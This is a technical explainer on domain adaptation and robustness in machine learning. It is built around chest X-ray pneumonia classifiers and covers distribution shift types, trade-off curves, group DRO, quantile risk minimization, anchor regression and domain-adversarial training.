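# Adapting a Model to One Domain and Keeping It Robust to Others

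## Target domains, unseen domains and what counts as a trade-off

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on data from some places and then use it in others. A classifier that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays may be trained on images from one hospital and used at another, where the scanners, patients and radiologists' habits differ and the model often makes more mistakes. The usual remedy is to adapt the model by training it further on data from the new hospital, which tends to help. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on X-ray reading in Thailand, reports that models frequently degrade away from their home institution and that local adaptation had closed much of the gap for Thai patients. However, the adapted model may do worse than before at a third hospital, from which nobody has collected data. Researchers studying domain adaptation and robustness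 try to establish when such a loss is inherent in the problem and when a better method would have avoided it.

The running example is a study of pneumonia detection, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used X-rays from a third institution, the Indiana University network, only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai, 0.717 on those from NIH and 0.756 on those from Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to show that the network did worse there than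 at Mount Sinai.

### Domains and risk

*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), both surveys, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, written P(X, Y). In the example, X is a film and Y records whether it shows pneumonia. Mount Sinai is a domain because it has a particular mix of films and a particular frequency of the label "pneumonia" for each kind of film. One hospital can contain several domains. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency-department films without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared on 41.1% of inpatient films and 32.8% of emergency-department films.

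The risk of a model f on a domain D is its expected loss there:

R(f, D) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ], with (X, Y) drawn from D.

The loss ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the true label is Y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Whether a model appears to perform well in a new domain can depend on how the loss in performance is measured. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH films and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network still ranked films well. Averaged over the findings that each pair of sites shared, its AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, where a panel of radiologists had produced cleaner labels. But the cut-off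 scores tuned at NIH did not transfer. With them, the network detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford.

Suppose a team trains a model on Mount Sinai's films, NIH adapts it with its own films, and Indiana contributes nothing. Mount Sinai is then the source domain, NIH the target domain and Indiana an unseen domain. In the strict sense of "unseen", no data from the domain may be used in training, adaptation or model selection, which is the choice among finished versions of a model by comparing their scores. Zhou and colleagues list selection on a sample of the test domain among the procedures in use and warn that it distorts the results. Some papers use "unseen" more loosely. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes its test hospitals as "unseen during supervised training", which does not rule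 out using their unlabelled films in an earlier training stage, though a separate set of runs leaves one site out of both stages. The strict condition is difficult to verify for models pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images.

### How domains differ

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between domains, but the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and NIH's were 47. If a given film would receive the same diagnosis at either hospital, the age difference only changes how often each kind of film appears. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this kind of change "population shift" and point out that a predictor that is correct in one domain remains correct in the other. Errors arise when the model is too simple to fit both populations, or when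 the new hospital sends kinds of film that were rare in the training data. A change of scanner counts as covariate shift only if the new films reveal as much about the disease as the old ones did.

*Label shift* is a change in the proportions of the labels, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. The standard illustration, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same in each patient as before. If a shadow is ten times as common on films with pneumonia as on films without, Bayes' rule gives a film with that shadow an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films carried the label, but only 11% at NIH, where 1.2% did. P(Y | X) therefore changes too, but only because the proportions do, so a hospital that knows its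 own proportions can correct for the shift by reweighting the training examples.

In *conditional shift* the relation between inputs and labels itself changes, in a way that no difference in proportions explains. The labelling software at Mount Sinai marked a film positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at NIH or Indiana, so that identical films could carry opposite labels. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared models across several X-ray collections and presented evidence that this sort of disagreement over labels, more than any difference in the images, explains why they transfer badly. Castro and colleagues call it "annotation shift" and see no clear remedy short of labelling some of the data again. (They match the term "conditional shift"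 to something else, a disease that shows itself differently in the body.)

Real hospitals usually differ in more than one of these ways. Mount Sinai had older, sicker patients and a looser labelling rule, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each contributed to the 34.2%.

### Adaptation, generalization and fine-tuning

Three research programmes respond to these differences. They diverge in the data they allow themselves and in the risk they try to reduce.

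| Approach | Data it may use | Risk it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Source data, or a model trained on them, plus target data with or without labels | Risk on the target domain |
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from one or more source domains | Average or worst risk over unseen domains |
| Fine-tuning | A pretrained model plus target data, usually labelled | Risk on the target domain |

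Fine-tuning is a form of domain adaptation that takes a model pretrained on broad data and continues to train its weights on the target domain. The same model used without fine-tuning is called a zero-shot model. Other forms of adaptation are lighter. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), an automatic system for fitting a supplied imaging model to a new hospital, can adjust the incoming images, update the model's normalization, or train a small classifier on its features before it tries fine-tuning. Much of the adaptation literature assumes that the target data have no labels, and the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers adaptation only in that case.

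Domain generalization arose for problems where target data cannot be collected in time. Zhou and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper on sorting the cells in blood samples, where each patient is a new domain and no laboratory can label a patient's cells before the patient arrives. The goal is commonly formulated in two ways. *Domain Adaptation and Generalization on Functional Medical Images* (2022) states it as a worst case: choose the model f that minimises the largest risk R(f, D) over every possible domain D. Wang and colleagues describe a line of theory that treats domains as random draws from a larger population and minimises the average risk. The worst case over all conceivable domains is hopeless, since whatever the model has learned will be wrong in some domain, so any useful version has to restrict the domains in advance.

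Fine-tuning on NIH films minimises a loss that includes no Indiana data. Accuracy at Indiana can therefore fall without raising the training loss, and no score computed on NIH films will show the drop.

### Words that change meaning between literatures

Zhou and colleagues use "target domain" for a domain the model was not trained on, and Li and colleagues write about "unseen target domains", whereas papers on fine-tuning use "target" for the data they tune on. In the example, "target" could therefore mean either Indiana or NIH.

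The meaning of "in-distribution" also varies between papers. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, use it for the hospital that supplied the training data. One of their networks reached an AUC of 0.944 on the Spanish collection it was trained on and 0.646 on Stanford's. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), on a method for adapting language models, the term refers to the dataset used for fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use "reference distribution" instead, because a zero-shot model has not trained on the fine-tuning data. In the field of out-of-distribution detection, "out-of-distribution" mostly refers to inputs of a class that the model does not know, such as an image of a cat given to a pneumonia classifier (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021).

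From here on, the target domain is the one we adapt the model to, a source domain is one whose data the model was trained on before adaptation, and an unseen domain is one that supplied no data for either step.

### Three losses after adaptation

When NIH has adapted the Mount Sinai model, its accuracy may fall in more than one place.

A model's performance at Mount Sinai may fall after it is fine-tuned on data from elsewhere. This is *forgetting*, or "catastrophic forgetting" when it is severe. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection*, use the term for a drop on the earlier dataset after fine-tuning on a new one. Anyone who still has the source data can measure it.

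Performance may fall at Indiana, a domain that played no part in the work, and this is *lost robustness*. Measuring it requires data from such a domain, and the result may vary with the domain and the model. *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation* describes a tumour-outlining model whose overlap score rose by 14 percentage points at an Indian hospital after retraining, with no change on an unseen third dataset. *VLA-Retain* (2026) reports mixed results for five models that control robots from camera images. After tuning for a changed camera view, X-VLA gained 69.4 points under that condition and lost 4.6 on average under others. NORA-1.5 gained only 28.7 points and lost 10.1 on average and 17.8 under the worst condition. OpenVLA-OFT came out slightly ahead even under the other conditions. The size of the gain was thus a poor guide to the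 size of the loss, and the average over unseen conditions hid much larger drops in single ones.

Authors do not always distinguish forgetting from lost robustness. *OptProver* (2026), on a theorem-proving model tuned to optimization problems, describes forgetting as the danger and tests for it on two benchmarks outside the tuning domain. These benchmarks measure forgetting only to the extent that the original model had trained on similar problems.

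A model may also fail on inputs that someone has altered to fool it, for instance by adding a pattern too faint for a radiologist to notice. Resistance to such attacks is called *adversarial robustness*, and it has its own methods and trade-offs. The losses considered below arise without an adversary.

### The trade-off curve

Imagine a chart with one point for every possible model, its target accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on an unseen domain on the vertical. Write A(f, T) and A(f, U) for the two accuracies. The trade-off curve gives, for each level a of target accuracy, the best unseen accuracy that any model of at least that level attains:

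C(a) = max A(f, U) over all models f with A(f, T) ≥ a.

The curve can never rise from left to right, because a higher a leaves fewer models to choose from. Where it is flat, target accuracy can increase without reducing the best achievable performance on the unseen domain. Where it slopes down, every gain on the target lowers that performance, and the models there form a Pareto frontier. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) describes this frontier for objectives in general as one where none can improve without another getting worse.

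A fine-tuned model that has gained accuracy on the target domain and lost it on an unseen domain may have moved along the trade-off curve, which shows the best unseen-domain accuracy possible at each target accuracy. In that case no method could have kept both accuracies, and the only decision left is which matters more. Or the model may be below the curve, where the loss is avoidable because some other model has the same target accuracy and does better on the unseen domain. Both cases look the same in a table of results.

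An experiment by Zech and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a forced trade-off from an avoidable loss. The team drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored an AUC of 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Networks can recognise an NIH film 99.95% of the time, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis in the skewed data, but it was no help at Indiana. A network that ignored this clue would have been less accurate on the skewed data, which suggests that the trade-off was forced. But a network that used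 the clue only on films resembling those from the two training hospitals might have scored 0.899 there and still scored 0.732 at Indiana. Nobody built such a network, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the loss at Indiana was avoidable.

In other cases, a later result has settled whether the trade-off was necessary. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, correctly labels 76.2% of the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark without fine-tuning and averages 73.3% on five shifted versions of the task, including sketches and sculptures. Retraining its final layer on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowers the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%. By averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, Wortsman and colleagues improved on earlier fine-tuned models by 4 to 6 points on the shifted sets without losing ImageNet accuracy, so the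 earlier models had fallen short of the best achievable trade-off. A starting model can fall short of it too. After tuning, *OptProver* solved 31 problems instead of 21 at the first attempt on a benchmark from outside its field. A driving model in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) became less robust after training on small amounts of footage from its target city, and a two-stage recipe meant to prevent this made the problem worse, nearly doubling the model's reaction to darkened images at the smallest amount. The paper attributes the damage to the recipe and the base model, not to fine-tuning itself.

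An avoidable loss can still be hard to avoid, because the curve takes in all models, including those that a developer could identify only with data from the unseen domain. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings altered robustness substantially, and that the best settings could not be identified from target accuracy alone. Each unseen domain also has its own curve, so a model may be on the curve for Indiana and well below the one for Hanoi.

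A single model that does better on both the target domain and unseen domains proves that an earlier drop in performance was avoidable. Repeatedly failing to find such a model does not prove that the drop was unavoidable, because the next attempt might succeed. Proving that a drop is unavoidable requires a mathematical argument that covers every possible model.

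## When one model cannot be best in every domain

For any given film, each hospital has a best diagnosis, the one that is most often right there for films that look the same. If every hospital has the same best diagnosis, a model can give it everywhere and lose nothing. If two hospitals have different best diagnoses, any model whose only input is the film must do worse than it could at at least one of them. Even when the best prediction is the same in every domain, a conflict can arise if the developer has restricted the models to a family too simple to make that prediction everywhere.

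### A feature that reverses

Suppose a classifier can use two signs on a film to diagnose pneumonia: a shadow in the lung and a marker that technicians place in the corner. The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the films at each hospital show pneumonia. The shadow gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital, so it is an *invariant feature*, meaning its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. The marker gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time at NIH, the target domain, but only 30% of the time at Indiana, the unseen domain, where technicians use it differently. It is a *domain-specific feature*, meaning it predicts the label in some domains but is useless or misleading in others. For a given diagnosis, errors from the two signs are independent.

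| Out of 100 films | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs right | 76 | 24 |
| Only the marker right | 19 | 6 |
| Only the shadow right | 4 | 56 |
| Both signs wrong | 1 | 14 |

When the two signs agree, the classifier should follow them at either hospital. When they disagree, the marker is usually right at NIH and the shadow is usually right at Indiana. A classifier that follows the marker scores 95% at NIH and 30% at Indiana, and one that follows the shadow scores 80% at both. No rule based on these two signs can beat 95% at NIH or 80% at Indiana. A classifier could follow the marker in some of the disagreements, but it would lose 3.3 points at Indiana for each point it gained at NIH. The trade-off curve is therefore a straight line between the two policies, and no training method can get above it.

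Which end of the line is better depends on the share p of cases that come from Indiana. The marker scores 95 − 65p percent overall and the shadow scores 80, so the marker is better only when p is below 15/65, or about 23%.

Conditional shift does not always force such a conflict. If the marker were right 85% of the time at Indiana, its relation to the disease would still differ between the hospitals, but a classifier should follow it at both. The conflict starts when the marker's accuracy at Indiana drops below the shadow's 80%. A model that must report probabilities faces a conflict whenever the relation changes, because the best probability to report changes too. Label shift can also force a conflict. In the earlier example, a shadow meant an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH, so the best diagnosis for the same film differs between the hospitals.

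The argument holds only if the classifier cannot tell which hospital a film comes from. If it could, it would follow the marker only at NIH. Experiments are also needed to find out how often real features reverse like this.

### A model too simple for both domains

Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label is the same in every domain, but the best model can still differ between domains. For example, if the true relation is y = x² and the developer fits a straight line, the best line for a target domain with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] differs from the best line for an unseen domain with inputs spread evenly over [1, 2].

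| Model | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Best line for [0, 1]: y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Best line for [1, 2]: y = 3x − 13/6 | 1.34 | 0.0056 |
| Best shared line: y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Quadratic: y = x² | 0 | 0 |

The curve is steeper on the right, so a line that fits well there has to be steeper too. The best shared line has 16 times the error of a line fitted to each interval separately. Statisticians call a family of models *misspecified* when no member matches the true relation. *GRIT* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the label depends on a feature in the same way in every domain, but the best slope still differs between domains.

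The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples whose inputs are more common in the domain of interest. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts Shimodaira's finding from 2000 that a misspecified model fitted without the correction can be far from the best one for the new domain, while a well-specified model does not need it. Weighting selects a different point on the curve, but it cannot produce a line that fits both intervals. Here it could not even find the best line for [1, 2], because the training data contain practically no inputs from that range.

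### Covariate shift without a conflict

With a family rich enough to contain the true relation, covariate shift forces no trade-off at all. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. Ordinary maximum likelihood, fitted to the training domain alone, comes within a constant factor of the best that any algorithm can guarantee on the new domain. Its excess risk there shrinks in proportion to

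Tr( I_U I_S⁻¹ ) / n,

where n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_U are the Fisher information matrices of the training and unseen domains, which measure how sharply data from each would pin down the model's parameters. Take a model with one parameter, y = bx plus noise. If inputs in the unseen domain are ten times as large, a small mistake in b matters a hundred times as much to the squared error, and the developer needs a hundred times as many examples to reach the same risk. The shift makes learning more expensive, but a developer who can pay for the data gives up nothing on the training domain.

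*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports a compatible result for training on several domains at once. Given enough examples, ordinary training on the pooled data finds the ideal predictor under covariate shift, and so does invariant risk minimization, a method designed to discard domain-specific features.

It is less clear how far this applies to neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are so expressive that they are approximately well-specified. But their theorem also requires the training data to determine every parameter, and a very flexible model may fail that condition. A network trained only on [0, 1] can match x² perfectly there and diverge from it after 1, because the data doesn't constrain it beyond that point. Its error on [1, 2] is then large, even though there is no trade-off between fitting the two intervals. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in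 Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the theory of how covariate shift interacts with misspecification as still fairly immature.

### Average or worst case

When a conflict exists, the developer chooses a point on the curve by choosing the training objective. Suppose all hospitals are the same size, and one in ten uses the marker as Indiana does while the rest use it as NIH does. Minimising average risk selects the marker, which is right in 88.5% of cases. Minimising the worst risk selects the shadow, because its lowest accuracy at any hospital is 80%, compared with 30% for the marker.

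More data from these hospitals would not settle which is correct. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer who is unwilling to favour some possible domains over others can call one model better than another only when it is at least as good in all of them. This rule cannot rank most pairs of models on a trade-off curve.

There is no data from the unseen domain, so every method below uses differences within the training data as a stand-in and assumes something about how new domains will resemble the old ones.

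### Worst-group risk and Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, limit the worst case to groups that the developer names in advance. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or *group DRO*, chooses the model f that minimises

max over groups g of E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ], with (X, Y) drawn from group g.

Minimizing the worst group's risk guards against test data that mix the groups in any new proportions, because no mixture can have a higher risk than its worst group. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight of groups with high loss, and scales each example's effect on the model by its group's weight. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

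To test the method, the team built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the four combinations of bird type and background form groups of very unequal size. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The team fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, and measured its accuracy on the worst group and its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

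| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7. The large gains required strong regularization, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, to stop the network from fitting every training image. A network that fits them all has near-zero loss in every group, so the average and worst-case objectives no longer conflict. With default settings, group DRO reached only 76.9% on the worst Waterbirds group, and it did no better than ordinary training on a dataset of celebrity photographs. Under the same heavy penalty, ordinary training scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 96.6% and 84.6%. Group DRO was better on both measures,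 so the ordinary network was well below the trade-off curve. Adjusting for overfitting in small groups raised worst-group accuracy further, to 90.5%, and lowered the average to 93.7%.

Even this smaller loss is avoidable in principle, because the bird determines the label whatever the background, and a model that recognised every bird would score 100% in all four groups. The loss plausibly arises because the network recognises birds imperfectly, and when a bird is hard to make out, the background is a good guide to the label on average. Seven years later, the figures for networks of this kind have changed little. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists group DRO at 93.4% average and 91.6% worst-group accuracy, and a method that retrains only a network's last layer at 93.3% and 92.3%. The similar results from two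 different methods suggest, but don't prove, a limit for this network and dataset.

Group DRO also depends on the developer having examples that break the pattern. If every waterbird in the training set were over water, there would be no group whose weight the algorithm could raise to correct the error. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) handles that case with an extra stage of pretraining that makes the model's internal representation insensitive to backgrounds, and keeps worst-group accuracy above 90%. Each group also has to look the same at test time as in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods when the mix of species within the minority group changed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore indicates how well a model handles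 new proportions of familiar groups, which is narrower than accuracy on an unseen domain.

### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, reject both the average and the worst case. A good average can conceal a large number of domains where the model does badly, and the worst case may be very unlikely to occur. They propose to treat domains as random draws from some population Q and to ask for good performance in a chosen share α of them:

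minimise t over models f, subject to Pr[ R(f, D) ≤ t ] ≥ α, with D drawn from Q.

Setting α to 1 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median domain. In the example with one reversed hospital in ten, the marker gives a 5% error rate in nine out of ten hospitals, so any α up to 0.9 selects the marker. A higher α selects the shadow, which gives a 20% error rate in every hospital.

The algorithm measures the model's risk on each training domain, fits a smooth distribution to those risks, and minimises its α-quantile. The smooth distribution allows for domains somewhat worse than any in the training data, and it extends to higher risks when the training risks are more spread out. When α is close to 1, the algorithm therefore favours models whose risk is the same in every training domain.

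On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, training for the worst known domain did little to help a model in a new one. The model must say whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). The digit's shape gives the correct label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training scored 27.9% on the test domain. Group DRO, which trains for the worst training domain, scored 29.0%, because colour is more accurate than shape even in that domain. Quantile risk minimization scored 71.4% when it followed a period of ordinary training, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits, but only 53.4% from a random start.

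The results on natural data are milder. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing, an α of 0.9 cut the loss at the 90th percentile of cameras from 2.73 to 1.81 and the average loss from 1.31 to 0.98. Ordinary training had therefore not reached the best available trade-off between the two. Eastwood and colleagues caution that the 48 cameras may not be a representative sample. On a large collection of molecules, an α of 0.99 more than halved the loss in the worst domain, from 16.04 to 7.16, but raised the average loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053.

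The parameter α can be interpreted as a probability only if the training domains are a random sample of the domains where the model will be used. For example, the paper suggests that a developer could train a model on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and deploy it in all US hospitals. Its risk should then stay within the guaranteed level in about a fraction α of those hospitals. The paper acknowledges that domains are rarely independent, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals could invalidate the guarantee.

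### Anchor regression

Another way to limit the worst case is to limit the size of the shift. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do this for linear models. The method needs an *anchor* A, a variable that records where the training data came from, such as the hospital, and that nothing else in the data influences. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

E[ ((I − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))² ] + γ E[ (P_A(Y − Xᵀb))² ].

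Here Y − Xᵀb is the prediction error, I leaves it unchanged, and P_A replaces it with the part that the anchor can predict. If the anchor is a hospital label, that part is the average error at each hospital. The first term penalises errors within hospitals, and the second penalises a model that predicts too high at one hospital and too low at another. The formula is ordinary least squares when γ = 1. If γ = 0, the second term vanishes, so differences in average error between hospitals don't affect the fit. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which under further assumptions is the causal effect of X on Y.

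Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that if the data come from a linear causal model, the quantity above equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifted domains. The shifts go in the same directions as the differences within the training data and are up to √γ times as large.

One of their examples is small enough to work through. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a hidden variable H influences both the input and the label: X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but because of H a high X also signals a higher Y than that effect alone would produce. Working out the minimum gives b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). In a new domain X loses its dependence on A and moves by a fixed amount t instead, which produces these errors:

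| γ | Coefficient b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 2.24 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each row is best for some size of shift, and a larger γ reduces accuracy when the shift is small. Setting γ to 5 gives a guarantee for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, but the causal coefficient performs better than this setting once the shift exceeds about 3.5. For normally distributed data, γ can also be interpreted as a quantile. A value of 3.84 minimises the error level that the model stays within for 95% of anchor values.

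The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions that the anchor never produced. The causal coefficient is not robust to every shift either. In another of the paper's examples, the hidden variable shifts, and the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested the method on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. They predicted a blood marker of kidney function a day ahead, using a version built on decision trees, which the linear guarantee does not cover. With a well-chosen γ, squared error in databases left out of training fell by around 1% in four cases and around 3% at a children's hospital in China. Even the small gains had some value, because in several databases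 a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many of them to match the improvement. But a developer has to choose γ without seeing data from the new hospital. Holding out one training database at a time usually led to a γ between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual hospitals. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients was as good as one trained on all the other data, so a little local data helped more there than the choice of objective.

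### Are worst-case objectives too cautious?

A common objection to worst-case training is that it sacrifices accuracy to prepare for domains that will never occur. In the anchor example, the causal coefficient is safe against any shift in X, but its error is 5.00 instead of 3.00 when X does not shift. Sagawa and colleagues accept the objection for broad sets of possible domains, which they say can lead to models optimised for implausible distributions.

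Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, identify another fault in minimising worst-case risk, which arises even when every domain is plausible. The rule focuses on the noisiest domain, even if no model can do much better there. In their example, one domain always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 at random. The developer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both, and risk is the average squared error. Predicting 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 in the steady domain and 0.29 in the random one, and predicting 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-case rule picks 0.6, which lowers the risk by 0.03 in the random domain but raises it by 0.21 in the steady one. They propose minimising the largest *regret* instead, meaning the risk in a domain minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves there. The problem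 seems to be real, since error in the intensive-care data varied far more between databases than any choice of γ could change it. But Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case where minimising regret fails, because it rejects a model with risks of just over 0.5 in one domain and 0.4 in the other in favour of one with risks of 0.5 and 0.9.

When worst-case training is criticized as too cautious, the usual response is to shrink the set of domains it considers. Developers can do this with named groups, α or γ, and on Waterbirds the remaining drop in performance was 3.5 points. How well this works depends on how well the developer guesses what will change. On ColoredMNIST the set was too small, and group DRO gave almost no protection.

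The right level of caution also depends on who bears the errors. Singh and colleagues argue that the person using the model, such as a doctor who knows the local patients, should choose that level, but that engineers usually choose it in advance. They propose training against the whole range of objectives, from average to worst case, and letting the user set the level of caution when the model is in use.

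## Making features look the same in every domain, and what it costs

The objectives above use labelled data from several domains, but often a developer has labels from only one. Suppose Mount Sinai supplies labelled films and NIH supplies films without labels. A popular approach, *representation alignment*, is to train a network so that its features, the numbers it computes from a film before making a diagnosis, have the same distribution at both hospitals. One might then expect a classifier that works on Mount Sinai's features to work on NIH's too.

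### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave this expectation a mathematical basis. They proved that every classifier f in a chosen family satisfies

R(f, T) ≤ R(f, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where S is the source domain and T the target domain. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

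R(f, S) is the source error, which the developer can measure on labelled films. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two domains differ for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the films at each hospital, and d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the two hospitals' shares for any such pair. The best joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the family can reach.

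To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of f is at most the target error of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree on target films. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source films by at most ½ d(S, T). They can disagree on a source film only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source films is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

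Measuring divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a closely related quantity can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Zech and colleagues found an accuracy of 99.95% for NIH films. If the classifier were that accurate on both hospitals' films, the estimate would be 1.998. Half of that is almost 1, so the bound would allow nearly any target error. Alignment is meant to lower the estimate.

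Calculating the best joint error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assumed it would be small in cases where anyone would attempt adaptation. If it is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains.

### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents DANN, a network that reduces the source error and the divergence together. Its feature extractor turns each image into features, which a label predictor uses to predict the label and a domain classifier uses to guess the image's domain. Each training batch is half source images and half target images. The label predictor trains only on the source half, and the domain classifier trains on both.

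The feature extractor's weights change so as to minimise

label loss − c × domain loss,

so it learns features that help the label predictor and confuse the domain classifier. The number c sets how much weight alignment receives. Ganin and colleagues raised it gradually from 0 towards 1, because the domain classifier gives unreliable signals early in training. To run all this in standard software, they placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the correction that comes back.

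The tests of DANN used several pairs of image collections. One pair was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which contains the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic to real house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Real house numbers to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
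| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

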